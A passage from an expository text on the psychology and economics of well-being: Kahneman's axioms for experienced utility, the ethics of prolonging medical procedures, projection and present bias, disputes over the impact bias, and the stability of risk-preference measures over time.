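The function v is included because a rating of −4 may be worse than one of −2 without being exactly twice as bad. Comparisons of duration show how much worse it is. If three minutes at −2 are just as bad as one minute at −4, then v(−4) is three times v(−2). By Theorem 2, Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if the ranking follows ∫ f(t) dt, the plain area under the curve. The function v is unnecessary when the ratings are evenly spaced.

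The proof of Theorem 1 divides a profile into equal slices. By Axiom 3, each slice's contribution is independent of the others, so the contributions can be summed. By Axiom 1, a feeling counts the same in every slice. For example, a minute of pain before a neutral hour and a minute of pain after one are both equivalent to the minute of pain alone. As the slices get thinner, the sum approaches the integral.

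Suppose an hour contains 20 minutes at +3, then 10 minutes at −4, then 30 minutes at +1. With evenly spaced ratings, its total is 60 − 40 + 30 = 50. Reversing the hour gives 30 − 40 + 60, which is also 50. Whatever v is, reversing the hour only reorders the three terms, so the total depends only on the time spent at each level. This result relies on giving all moments equal weight. If each ten minutes counted a tenth less than the ten before, the total would be about 44 for the original hour and 35 for the reversed one.

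Total utility does not depend on the date of the evaluation, because each profile measures time from the start of its own episode. The hour's total is 50 whether someone calculates it that evening or ten years later. If a holidaymaker's verdict changes between the third week and the seventh, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong as an estimate of total utility.

Temporal monotonicity follows from the first two axioms alone. Let p be a period of pain and n a neutral period of the same length. At every moment f & n is at least as good as f & p, so by Axiom 2, f & n ≽ f & p. By Axiom 1, f & n ~ f. Therefore f ≽ f & p, and the added pain cannot have raised the total. By the same steps, added pleasure cannot lower it. So someone who rejects separability, or doubts that ratings are evenly spaced, can still hold that the students who chose the longer cold-water trial chose the worse one.

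### One scale for every moment

To defend the measurement of feelings, Kahneman and colleagues compare them with temperature. A person who keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a pail of warmer water will eventually report that neither hand feels hot or cold. Different temperatures can therefore produce the same neutral feeling. Ratings of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks also follow orderly curves that are similar from person to person. In the first colonoscopy study, doctors' ratings of a patient's overall discomfort correlated .67 with the patient's own.

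Pain during one kind of examination is an easy case for rating experience on a single scale. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, asks whether a stubbed toe and a humiliating rebuke belong on the same scale, and doubts that the neutral point stays fixed as people adapt. Someone who becomes rich enough for caviar may rate tuna lower than before. This is no problem for the theory if tuna now gives them less pleasure, but it is a problem if they have started to call "neutral" a feeling they would once have called pleasant. Researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

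Kahneman (1999) concedes part of this in *Objective happiness*. He accepts that separate systems in the brain seem to handle good and bad and can be active together, but still finds a single value for each moment useful. In *Living, and thinking about it*, Kahneman and Riis allow that people may not be able to weigh headaches, guilt and beautiful music against one another through untrained introspection, but add that the usual survey question about life satisfaction requires them to do the same. People can more easily tell whether a moment is good or bad than how good or bad it is, so one of the paper's suggestions is to ask them whether they want the present situation to continue or end.

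How much this matters depends on the comparison. The cold-water case requires only that each added second was unpleasant, which the students' quick withdrawal of their hands supports. The invented hour also depends on how intense the pain is relative to the pleasure. Its total is positive because the painful minutes are, on average, only about 2.2 times as intense as the pleasant ones, which last five times as long. If v(−4) were −12 and the other values stayed the same, the total would be −30. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that addicts who do not regret their addiction make an error of this kind, remembering intense pleasure and mild pain with little regard for how long each lasted.

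### Order, meaning and later memories

Kahneman and colleagues apply the separability axiom to feelings, not to events. They agree that it fails for events, since whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether the morning was spent playing tennis or at a computer. But the walk feels worse after a morning of tennis, so its lower rating already includes the effect of the order. The same applies to anticipation, since dread before an operation is unpleasant while it lasts and is counted then.

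The reply fails where order or meaning matters without anyone feeling it. Suppose two people work hard for years and have identical feelings hour by hour. One person's work succeeds and the other's comes to nothing, but neither ever finds out. Their total utility is equal. Anyone who thinks the successful person's life went better has to deny that a utility profile contains everything relevant to how well a life goes, which is a more basic disagreement than one about Axiom 3. Mitrouchev considers separability and the equal weighting of all moments the theory's weakest parts philosophically. Kahneman and colleagues have a reasonable defence of equal weighting, at least. Discounting the future may suit a person deciding now, but nobody evaluates total utility from any particular point in time.

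Remembering is also an experience, which raises a different difficulty. Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens with pleasure to a long symphony until a scratch on the disc makes a shocking noise near the end. They argue that such an ending ruins only the memory, although people say it ruins the whole experience, and that the remembering self (their name for the person looking back on an experience) "is sometimes simply wrong".

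"Ruined" is wrong as a report on the preceding half-hour, but the listener may stay annoyed for days, and those moments have instant utility too. Kahneman acknowledges in a note to *New Challenges to the Rationality Assumption* (1997) that temporal monotonicity does not apply when the added pain or pleasure alters relief, afterglow or the feelings that come with later recollection. The theory can include such effects by extending the episode. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of an episode that includes both a Kenyan safari and the slide shows and storytelling afterwards.

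In 2024 the behavioural scientist Daniel Read argued that this extension has no natural stopping point. Someone invited to a party enjoys looking forward to it, then attending it, and may get a little pleasure from recalling it for years afterwards. To say that one episode contributes more than another, researchers would need to be able to add the episode to a life without changing any other part of that life, a condition Read calls personal independence. He could not think of any episode that meets this condition, and a painful colonoscopy certainly does not. The only safe unit might be a whole life, which nobody can measure.

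Some comparisons do not need full independence. To rank two episodes, we need only know that their after-effects differ by no more than the episodes themselves do. In the cold-water trials, the students felt more pleasurable relief when the short trial ended, which counts in its favour, and the memory of either trial is unlikely to have given them much pleasure or pain later. Colonoscopy is different because patients may dread the next one for weeks.

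### Experience as the standard

Kahneman and colleagues say the theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant criterion. They add that such cases certainly exist but do not include all human outcomes. The axioms describe how to add up experience once someone has decided that experience is what counts, but they cannot supply that judgment.

Read proposed that, besides personal independence, the judgment requires comprehensiveness, meaning that the measure must capture everything a person feels at that moment. A colonoscopy patient who rates pain may also feel fear, hope or even curiosity. A guest who is asked at a party how happy they are may report only the happiness that comes from the party. If the ratings leave such feelings out, their sum is the total of one feeling, not total utility. Read provisionally concluded that there may be very few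 cases, or even none, in which anyone can confidently make the judgment.

Even a complete measure of a person's moments might omit something important. Read's example is Vincent van Gogh, who according to legend struggled all his life to master his art and got no reward for it. His moments may have added up to less than those of a contented, unremarkable person, but he might still have preferred his own life. Other people's interests can matter too, as when a profiteer enjoys an afternoon at someone else's expense or a martyr suffers for others' benefit.

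Van Gogh, though, could have known exactly how much he suffered and judged the paintings worth it, so his preference would not have been a mistake about experience. The cold-water students gained nothing comparable from the extra half-minute, and their choices followed a mistaken belief about which trial had hurt less.

Kahneman later doubted that most people would make the value judgment his theory requires. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said he had gradually become convinced that people want to be satisfied with their lives, as they remember them, rather than happy in his moment-by-moment sense. This claim about what people want does not contradict the axioms, but it means they apply to fewer cases.

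### Lengthening a procedure to improve its memory

In a 1994 lecture, Kahneman imagined a doctor who has just finished examining a patient in intense pain. The doctor could stop at once or prolong the examination with milder pain so that the patient remembers it less badly. Should the doctor ask for consent to prolong it? A philosopher's blog post, *Preferring more pain to less* (2013), quotes the passage and observes that patients in pain would presumably refuse, and would later envy a friend whose doctor had gone ahead without asking.

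Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, favours stopping at once. He suggests that pain is bad in itself, whoever has it and whenever in life it comes, so there should be as little of it as possible. Enjoyment is good because it is good for the person who has it, so that person's valuation should decide. If a concertgoer would rather leave after the best piece, nobody should insist on another pleasant half-hour. Kahneman and colleagues' theory has no such asymmetry between pain and enjoyment, since the extra music raises total utility. Broome admits that the evidence is against there being a coherent way to work out this asymmetry. His premise also doesn't settle whether to stop at once, because if pain is bad whenever it comes, a doctor should also count the pain of an undetected cancer, which a few extra minutes might help to prevent.

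Other philosophers have found the case against prolonging the episode weaker than Broome did. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects his explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. She argues that people's preference for the longer episode can be interpreted in several ways, each introducing a different value that bears on what the doctor should do. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) draws on pain research to support her and concludes that the issue places no pressing moral demand on doctors. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, also sees no serious dilemma.

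In the trial by Redelmeier and colleagues, the extra three minutes added roughly 5 units of pain, based on the lengthened group's average final pain of 1.7, where a unit is one minute at one point on the ten-point scale. The ordinary examination totalled about 100 units (an average of 3.7 over 27 minutes). If dread belongs on the same scale, sparing a patient ten minutes of dread at half a point would offset the extra pain. A supporter of total utility could therefore favour the longer procedure without treating the patient's memory as authoritative. However, the trial did not measure how much patients dreaded a repeat in the years that followed.

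Better health is the more obvious benefit. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, argues that milder memories would bring more people back for screening, so doctors would find disease earlier and treat it more cheaply. He treats the trial's higher return rate as established, although it was significant only after adjustment. Among patients who were otherwise unlikely to return, 43% came back in the lengthened group and 32% in the ordinary group. Among those likely to return anyway, the figures were 72% and 71%, so any benefit seems to have gone to the patients who were unlikely to return. If that pattern is real, a doctor would have no reason to lengthen everyone's procedure.

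Armitage's main objection concerns consent. Doctors need not explain every detail of a procedure, but patients would probably consider extra pain with no immediate clinical benefit significant, so they should be told about it. Telling them might weaken the effect, as a placebo can stop working once the patient knows what it is, but nobody has tested this. He argues that without disclosure the practice is not even a nudge, which steers people but leaves them free to choose otherwise, because patients cannot refuse something they do not know about.

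He also considers the doctrine of double effect, which under certain conditions permits a harm that a doctor foresees but does not intend. He thinks this defence fails partly because the doctor intends the extra pain as a means to the better memory. This is doubtful, because the mildness of the last minutes improves the memory, and on the peak-end rule painless minutes would improve it more. The remaining discomfort therefore looks more like a side effect of leaving the instrument in place. His stronger reason is that the doctrine requires the benefit to be unobtainable without the harm, and doctors can encourage people to return in other ways, such as by reducing the worst pain with better pain relief.

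The consent objection holds whichever measure of the patient's welfare is right. Even if the longer procedure lowers a patient's lifetime pain, the patient has a claim to decide whether to make that trade. A doctor could describe the trade beforehand, when the patient is not in pain, and accept the patient's decision.

### Consequences of accepting or rejecting the theory

If the theory is right and experience is the relevant standard, a remembered verdict can be factually wrong, as a guess at a restaurant bill can. Choices based on it can be wrong too, which weakens one common argument for leaving people alone, that they generally know what is good for them. Kahneman and colleagues think the value of freedom and the risk that officials will abuse coercive power are better reasons for restraint, and they do not conclude that others should choose for people.

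Accepting the theory would also change what researchers ask. When researchers can collect only later reports, Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, so that duration gets its proper weight. *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) explores whether governments could assess policies by measured experience instead of stated preferences, for example with day reconstruction.

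If the theory is wrong, or if experience is not what matters in a given case, a verdict is not mistaken merely because it departs from the sum of the moments. It can still contain factual errors, as when the cold-water students misjudged which trial had been colder. Mitrouchev suggests that economists might then base welfare on remembered utility, or return to decision utility, since he finds little solid evidence that choices and experience diverge. The cold-water choices are such evidence, but they come from a narrow setting.

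Kahneman and Riis take a middle position and recommend measuring experience and evaluation separately, because people decide by their evaluations and care deeply about the story of their lives. But anyone who makes remembered utility the standard must also choose when to ask, because the basis of a verdict changes with delay and the idea of a remembered verdict gives no reason to prefer one date over another.

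## Preferences stated before an experience and during it

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked a small group of women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia during childbirth. The women answered about a month before labour, during it and about a month after the birth. Before labour and in its early stage, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, when contractions are strong and frequent, their preferences shifted abruptly towards avoiding pain. About a month after the birth, their preferences had shifted back.

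The women may have wanted something different while they were in pain, misjudged the pain beforehand, or given extra weight to immediate relief. The study could not separate these three explanations, because a woman in active labour is both in pain and deciding about the next few minutes. Response noise would not shift the women's preferences in the same direction at the same stage and then return them to where they began. A lasting preference change is also unlikely, because the women gave their original answer again after the labour, although by then they were relying on remembered utility and may have remembered the pain as milder than it was.

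By early labour the worst pain was hours away instead of weeks, yet the women's preferences had not changed. This hints that being closer to the pain is not enough on its own to change preferences. But the women may still have thought of pain a few hours away as "later", and the group was small.

### Snacks chosen a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) varied people's state and the delay separately. They visited 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam, either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and offered each a free snack to be delivered in a week. The employees knew whether the delivery would come after lunch or late in the afternoon. They could pick an apple, a banana, a chocolate bar, crisps or coated nuts. A week later the researchers returned at the promised time and asked each person what they wanted. Many people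 felt they should take what they had first picked, but the researchers told them they could have anything and denied having a record of the earlier choice.

The table shows the percentage of each group of 50 who chose an unhealthy snack. The last column is calculated from the published figures on how many people changed their minds.

| State when choosing ahead | State at delivery | Unhealthy, a week ahead | Unhealthy, on the spot |
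|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 82% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

People took their future hunger into account, choosing more unhealthy snacks when they expected to be hungry, but their current hunger also influenced them. For a late-afternoon delivery, when both groups would be equally hungry, 78% of employees who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who were sated. Loewenstein calls this difficulty in imagining oneself in another state an empathy gap. The gap was about as large for hungry people choosing for a sated future as for sated people choosing for a hungry one.

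When the snack arrived, about 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit switched to something unhealthy, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. If people had switched at random, many more would have switched to fruit. The evidence on hunger is less direct, because Read and van Leeuwen inferred hunger from the time of day instead of asking people how hungry they were.

The first choice may also have influenced the second. Among people who were sated at delivery, 82% of those who had chosen while hungry took an unhealthy snack, compared with 70% of those who had chosen while sated. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that planning to eat fruit made people somewhat more likely to eat it. They had not planned this comparison, and chance could easily produce a difference of six people in groups of 50. If the effect is real, asking people for a preference in advance changes the later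 answer that researchers want to compare it with.

### Projecting present tastes onto the future

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the empathy gap into a model. People, they propose, know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, where the state might be hunger, cold or a habit. Someone now in state s′ who tries to predict their utility in a future state s arrives at

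predicted utility = (1 − a) × u(c, s) + a × u(c, s′).

The number a ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the person predicts their future tastes perfectly, and at 1 they expect those tastes to match their present ones exactly.

Suppose a winter coat costs $100 and will last for 100 days of wear. It is worth an average of 90 cents a day to a shopper, or $90 in all, so she should not buy it. On a bitterly cold day, she would value a day's wear at $1.50. If a is 0.5, on that day she predicts an average value of 0.5 × $0.90 + 0.5 × $1.50 = $1.20, or $120 in total, and orders the coat. If it arrives on an average day, her prediction drops to $90 and she wants to return it. On a mild day, when a day's wear seemed worth only 40 cents, she would have predicted a total of $65 and not ordered it.

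Loewenstein and colleagues point out that these errors do not cancel out when buying is easier than returning. A shopper who passes a store every day needs only one cold day to buy a coat she should not have. If she passes up a good coat on a mild day, she can still buy it later.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, tested the prediction about returns on some two million orders of cold-weather clothing. They estimated that a temperature 30°F lower on the order date raised the probability of a return by 3.95 percent. Without projection bias, a cold day should either have no effect on returns or slightly reduce them, since cold days tend to follow one another and the clothing would be useful when it arrived. The effect is small, so the weather on the order date explains few individual returns. The evidence is still valuable because the customers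 were spending their own money and did not know that anyone was studying them.

The returns could reflect different errors. Someone who orders a coat on a freezing day may overestimate how much they will like wearing it in ordinary winter weather, or may expect a colder winter than the one that comes. Only the first is an error about tastes. Weather can also draw attention to one feature of a product. *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) reports that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drive vehicles depend heavily on the weather at the time of purchase, and treats both projection bias and salience as consistent with the results. Buchheim and Kolaska found the same dependence in advance ticket sales for an outdoor cinema, where buyers could have checked a reliable forecast for the evening. They also leave several psychological explanations open.

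An experiment with coffee mugs comes closer to isolating tastes, because a mug's value doesn't depend on the weather. People usually demand more to give up an object they own than they would have paid to get it. Loewenstein and Adler showed students a mug and asked half of them to imagine owning it and predict the lowest price at which they would sell. After a delay, everyone received a mug and named an actual price. Bushong (2025), in *Projection Bias*, reports that undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon predicted $3.73 on average and then asked for $5.40, while business students in Pittsburgh predicted $3.27 and asked for $4.56. Owning the mug raised its value to them by more than they had foreseen. Students who had made no prediction asked for even more, $6.46 and $4.98 respectively. This last difference is weak evidence because there were only 66 students in all, but like the snack study,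 it suggests that people's earlier answers restrain their later ones.

Loewenstein and colleagues say that virtually all the evidence they know on mispredicted tastes fits their model of projection bias, in which people underestimate how much their tastes will change. They allow one possible exception, which is that people expect to get used to noise but tend to become more irritated by it. At least one other finding does not fit the model. Read and van Leeuwen cite work by Kahneman and Snell in which people greatly overestimated how tired they would become of repeated music and food. People seem to predict their tastes from rough theories, which commonly lead them to underestimate change but can also lead them to overestimate it or get its direction wrong.

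### Giving extra weight to the present

Projection bias cannot explain all the changes in the snack table. People in the first row were hungry on both occasions, and people in the last row were sated on both. The model predicts no error for either group, because s and s′ are the same and the formula reduces to u(c, s) for any value of a. Yet unhealthy choices rose from 78% to 92% in the first row and from 26% to 70% in the last.

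Read and van Leeuwen attribute this rise to present bias, a tendency to give disproportionate weight to whatever happens immediately. Economists often describe it with a quasi-hyperbolic formula. If u₀ is utility now and u₁, u₂ and so on are the utilities of later periods, the person values the whole stream at

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The factor δ discounts each further period by the same proportion, so on its own it never reverses a preference between two fixed streams as they get closer. The factor β, which is below 1 for a present-biased person, applies to every period except the current one.

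Suppose fruit brings 2 units of utility when eaten and 10 later, through better health, while chocolate brings 6 when eaten and 4 later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1.

| | Fruit | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen a week ahead | 0.5 × (2 + 10) = 6 | 0.5 × (6 + 4) = 5 |
| Chosen on the spot | 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 | 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 |

A week ahead, the pleasure and the health benefit both lie in the future, so β discounts them equally and the person chooses fruit. When the snack will be eaten immediately, β no longer discounts the pleasure of eating, and the person chooses chocolate. They never misjudge how either snack will taste or what it will do for them. Read and van Leeuwen compare their participants to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is because they are feeling it, but they ask their future selves for restraint they will not exercise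 now.

### Separating the two explanations

Both projection bias and present bias can make someone abandon a plan, so a broken plan is poor evidence for either. For example, many households save less than they intended. Present bias could explain this, since it makes spending today always look unusually attractive. Loewenstein and colleagues show that projection bias could also contribute. People who grow used to a higher standard of living need more to feel satisfied, and under plausible assumptions they revise their spending upwards because they had not foreseen this.

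To detect projection bias, researchers can keep the delay constant and vary the state people are in when they choose. Present bias predicts no difference between the choices hungry and sated people make for the same afternoon next week, because β multiplies everything about that afternoon by the same amount. It therefore can't explain the 22-point difference in the snack study, but projection bias can. To detect present bias, researchers can keep the state constant and vary the delay, as the first and last rows of the table do.

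The people who chose while hungry for a time when they would be sated provide a sharper test, because the two biases pull them in opposite directions. Projection bias predicts that they would pick too many unhealthy snacks in advance and switch to fruit once they were no longer hungry. But none of those who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit, and about two-thirds of those who had chosen fruit gave it up. Projection bias affected the advance choices in this experiment, but present bias had more influence on who changed their mind.

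Researchers can also ask people to predict their own later choices. People with projection bias will get these predictions wrong, since anyone who recognised the error could correct it. People with present bias may predict the change accurately and take precautions against it, but some are unaware of their bias and wrongly expect to keep to their plans. A correctly predicted reversal is therefore good evidence of present bias, while an incorrect prediction could result from either bias.

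The separation becomes harder if a person's state also changes how patient they are. Researchers at Dundee offered people a reward now or a larger one later, once after they had eaten and once after a ten-hour fast. According to Neuroscience News' *Don't make major decisions on an empty stomach*, people were normally willing to wait 35 days for double the reward, but only 3 days when hungry. A formula with one fixed β and one fixed δ per person would not capture this change. In the childbirth study, pain could likewise have made the women less patient, as well as making immediate relief more valuable to them.

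### Predicting how strong feelings will be

The snack and catalogue studies recorded choices, from which researchers had to infer what people expected. Other psychologists ask people directly how good or bad they believe an experience will be, which is called predicted utility, and compare the answer with what they later report. *Affective Forecasting*, a review by Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, divides these predictions into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people are very accurate at predicting whether a feeling will be good or bad.

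Most reported errors in predicting feelings concern their strength and duration, and most are overestimates. Gilbert and colleagues found that assistant professors expected being granted or denied tenure to affect their happiness more than former assistant professors reported it had. In a study by Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel, people waiting for a kidney transplant predicted their quality of life a year later, with and without the transplant. After a year, those who had received a kidney had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those still waiting had a higher one. Wilson and Gilbert call this pattern the impact bias and attribute it partly to people's failure to foresee how well they will adapt, and partly to their tendency to focus on the event and overlook the rest of their lives.

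Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that the usual method exaggerates the bias. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will feel "in general" some days later. At that later time, they rate their general happiness without any mention of the event. If people take the first question to be about their feelings towards the event, the researcher is comparing answers to two different questions.

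Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students who favoured either Barack Obama or John McCain to predict how happy an Obama victory would make them. Their predictions were nearly identical whether the question was about their general happiness or their feelings about the result. One to three days after the election, the researchers randomly assigned the students to report one or the other. Students who reported their general happiness seemed to have badly overestimated the effect of the result. McCain's supporters were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted, and Obama's supporters were 0.48 standard deviations less happy. Among students who reported their feelings about the result, McCain's supporters had predicted almost exactly right and Obama's had slightly underestimated their happiness.

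Predictions correlated .89 with later feelings about the result, but only .30 with later general happiness. The .89 correlation overstates how well individuals predicted their own feelings, because it pools two groups who were at opposite ends of the scale both times. It would be high even if nobody could predict where they would fall within their own group. Some students may also have reported a political attitude, which is easy to predict, although the instructions asked for their emotion at that moment.

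The evidence that people misread the question is more direct. In a second study, 99 students predicted how happy they would feel "in general" if their candidate won. When Levine and colleagues offered them pairs of interpretations, between 75% and 81% said they had understood the question to be about the election. Students who had read it as intended predicted milder feelings. In a later study about exam grades, adding two clarifying questions reduced the share who misread it from 57% to 32%, and predictions became less extreme. At least some of the apparent error therefore arises because the predictions and the later reports measured different things, as with the gap between momentary reports and memories of a whole week.

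### The dispute over the impact bias

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. Average overestimation was large (0.80 standard deviations) when researchers asked about general feelings after a delay. It was 0.37 for delayed questions about feelings about the event, 0.16 for immediate questions about general feelings, and −0.01 for immediate questions about feelings about the event. The last three averages did not differ reliably from zero.

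Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many contrary studies, misclassified others, included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias, and recorded some results in the wrong direction. Their recalculation raised the figure for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53, and the figure for immediate ones from about zero to between 0.35 and 0.50. By their estimates, people overestimate the strength of their feelings even when everyone is answering the same question.

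In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine and colleagues answered that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded selected studies without stating a rule and applying it to all of them. They also noted that the ranking stayed the same when they dropped the disputed conditions, and delayed general questions still produced the most overestimation. That supports their claim that the question asked affects the result, but it does not show that people predict the strength of their feelings accurately. Each disputed category also contains only seven studies, so a few coding decisions can determine the result.

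One disagreement was about what counts as "immediately". Wilson and Gilbert thought it absurd to call a two-minute wait a delay, so Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment. In it, 94 people read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the article and rated how they felt. Their ratings averaged 4.33 if they were asked straight away, 3.41 if they first answered two questions about how well written and absorbing the article was, and 2.93 if they first watched a neutral two-minute video.

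The experiment shows that a short distraction has a large effect. It is weaker evidence that people predict their feelings accurately, because those who answered at once still felt somewhat less bad than the others had predicted. The difference of 0.29 standard deviations was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it is too large to treat as zero.

Neither the election study nor the combined analysis tested whether people know how long their feelings will last. Levine and colleagues accept that people often fail to anticipate how quickly they will adapt and overestimate how much they will think about an event. Wilson and his co-workers found that college football fans overestimated how much they would think about their team's wins and losses. When the fans first considered what else would occupy them in the days after the game, their predictions became more moderate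 but remained too extreme. In preliminary findings described in Grantome's summary of a research award to Lench and Levine, people overestimated how often and how long they would feel an emotion but were far more accurate about its intensity, which they tended to underestimate slightly. The evidence that people overestimate how long an event will affect them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overestimate how strongly they will feel when they think about it.

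## The same questions asked again months or years later

In most of the studies described so far, researchers asked their questions before and after an experience, such as a holiday, a birth or an election. In panel surveys, they ask the same people the same question every few months or years, whatever has happened to them in between. Economists and psychologists use the answers to judge whether a preference is a lasting feature of a person.

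### What a test-retest correlation hides

Researchers usually summarise a panel with the test-retest correlation, which measures how well people keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose five people rate their willingness to take risks at 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 out of 10, and five years later at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Everyone has become more cautious, but the correlation is 1. Similarly, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) report in *Risk Preference* that people's self-reported willingness to take risks falls as they age, although those who were bolder than their peers tend to remain so.

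Response noise lowers the correlation even when nobody has changed. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variance between people that is not random error. With a reliability of .6, 6 of every 10 units of variance reflect real differences between people and 4 are noise. Suppose people's true preferences at two dates correlate .9. The noise at one date has nothing to do with the noise at the other, so the two sets of answers share only .9 × 6 = 5.4 units of variance out of 10:

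observed correlation = .6 × .9 = .54.

The correlation of .54 could reflect large changes in people's preferences or an unreliable measure. A perfect measure would give this result if preferences at the two times really correlated .54, and a measure with a reliability of .54 would give it even if nobody had changed.

Measuring people over several different intervals helps to separate these cases. Noise costs as much after a week as after ten years, while real change usually builds up. The psychologists Anusic and Schimmack turned this into a formula for the correlation after t years:

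r(t) = reliability × [1 − c × (1 − sᵗ)].

Here c is the share of the reliable variance that comes from changeable influences, and s is how well those influences persist from one year to the next. If reliability is .6, c is .5 and s is .8, the correlation is .54 after one year and .40 after five, and it never falls below .30.

Reliability in this sense excludes only random error, so someone who misreads a question the same way every year makes the measure look more reliable.

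### Half a million people's attitudes to risk

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this model to 358 measures of risk preference. The data came from 33 panels, divided into 57 samples, with 579,114 respondents and 74,264 test-retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, and others asked how often they did something risky, such as drinking or smoking. The rest were choice tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

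| Kind of measure | Reliability (95% interval) | Least reliable domain | Most reliable domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated attitude | .61 (.52 to .70) | Work, .52 | Recreation, .66 |
| Reported behaviour | .60 (.42 to .78) | Ethical conduct, .18 | Smoking, .91 |
| Choice tasks | .25 (.17 to .34) | Insurance, .21 | Investment, .33 |

With a reliability of .25, answers to a choice task would correlate only .25 even if nobody's attitude to risk ever changed. That fits the earlier review by Mata and colleagues, which found correlations of about .2 after five years for lottery choices and about .5 for self-ratings. The choice tasks did badly even though most of them combined several choices, while most of the self-reports were single questions, and measures with several items were generally more reliable. However, choice tasks supplied only about 2% of the correlations and covered little besides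 money and work.

The high figure for smoking is not necessarily evidence of a stable taste for risk. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that reports of behaviour also reflect addiction and opportunity (people without a car, for example, cannot drive dangerously).

Self-reported attitudes were most stable in middle age and less stable among the young and the old, as were reports of drinking, drug use and smoking. The stability of choice-task answers did not vary noticeably with age. Men's and women's answers were about equally stable on every kind of measure. Longer intervals lowered the correlations for self-reports more than for choice tasks, whose correlations were much lower to begin with.

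Bagaïni and colleagues also compared different measures that the same people answered in the same wave. If the measures all captured one underlying preference, they should have ranked people in roughly the same order, but the average correlation was only .17. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because the expected correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The last two columns below apply that limit using the average reliabilities in the previous table, so they are rough.

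| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Limit set by noise | Observed ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attitude ratings | .41 | .61 | .67 |
| Two reports of behaviour | .21 | .60 | .35 |
| Two choice tasks | .20 | .25 | .80 |
| Attitude and choice task | .15 | .39 | .38 |
| Attitude and behaviour | .06 | .60 | .10 |
| Behaviour and choice task | .02 | .39 | .05 |

People's stated attitudes agree little with their reported behaviour. Both are fairly reliable, so noise cannot explain the weak agreement, and the two kinds of question seem to measure different things. Bagaïni and colleagues similarly found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in agreement between measures. Whether two measures were of the same kind and concerned the same part of life mattered much more.

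### Noisy measurement or preferences built on the spot

Researchers disagree about why choice tasks are so much less stable than self-reports. One possible explanation is that each person has a lasting attitude to risk, which a handful of lottery choices measures badly. If so, a person's answers should scatter at random around a fixed position, averaging many choices should produce a stable score, and different tasks should rank people similarly once researchers account for the noise.

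Alternatively, people may have no ready-made answer and partly construct one from whatever the question makes prominent. Repeating the same task might then produce the same answer because it prompts the same reasoning. But different tasks should shift answers in consistently different directions, so those answers should still disagree after correcting for noise.

Researchers in Basel and Berlin compared six such tasks in a single day with 1,507 young adults, who could win or lose real money. By the researchers' standard, everyone was risk-averse in the balloon task, but only 21% were in a game where people turned over cards for money until they stopped or hit a losing card. People's ranks on any two tasks correlated between .06 and .34, and correcting for measurement error changed these correlations little. The researchers also fitted three models of decision-making to three of the tasks,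 and the same model fitted best in all three tasks for only 17% of participants. They concluded that people may construct their preferences during the task.

Random error would not turn nearly four-fifths of a group from cautious to bold, so something about the tasks must have caused the change. The tasks could have done this without leading people to construct new preferences. Players of the balloon game have to learn how likely a balloon is to burst, and may stop early because they don't know the odds.

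The table above gives some support to the noise interpretation, because results from two choice tasks correlate, on average, almost as strongly as their low reliability allows. But that average includes pairs of very similar tasks, and the reliability estimate is uncertain. Choice tasks also don't always have low reliability. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) reports high reliability for two choice tasks and describes individual characteristics as "remarkably stable over time".

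Both readings are probably partly right. Noise explains why someone answers the same lottery question differently next year, and construction more easily explains why a change of format shifts a whole group's answers. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to give the same people several tasks repeatedly. If people construct their preferences during a task, part of each person's answer should recur whenever they repeat that task but not carry over to the others.

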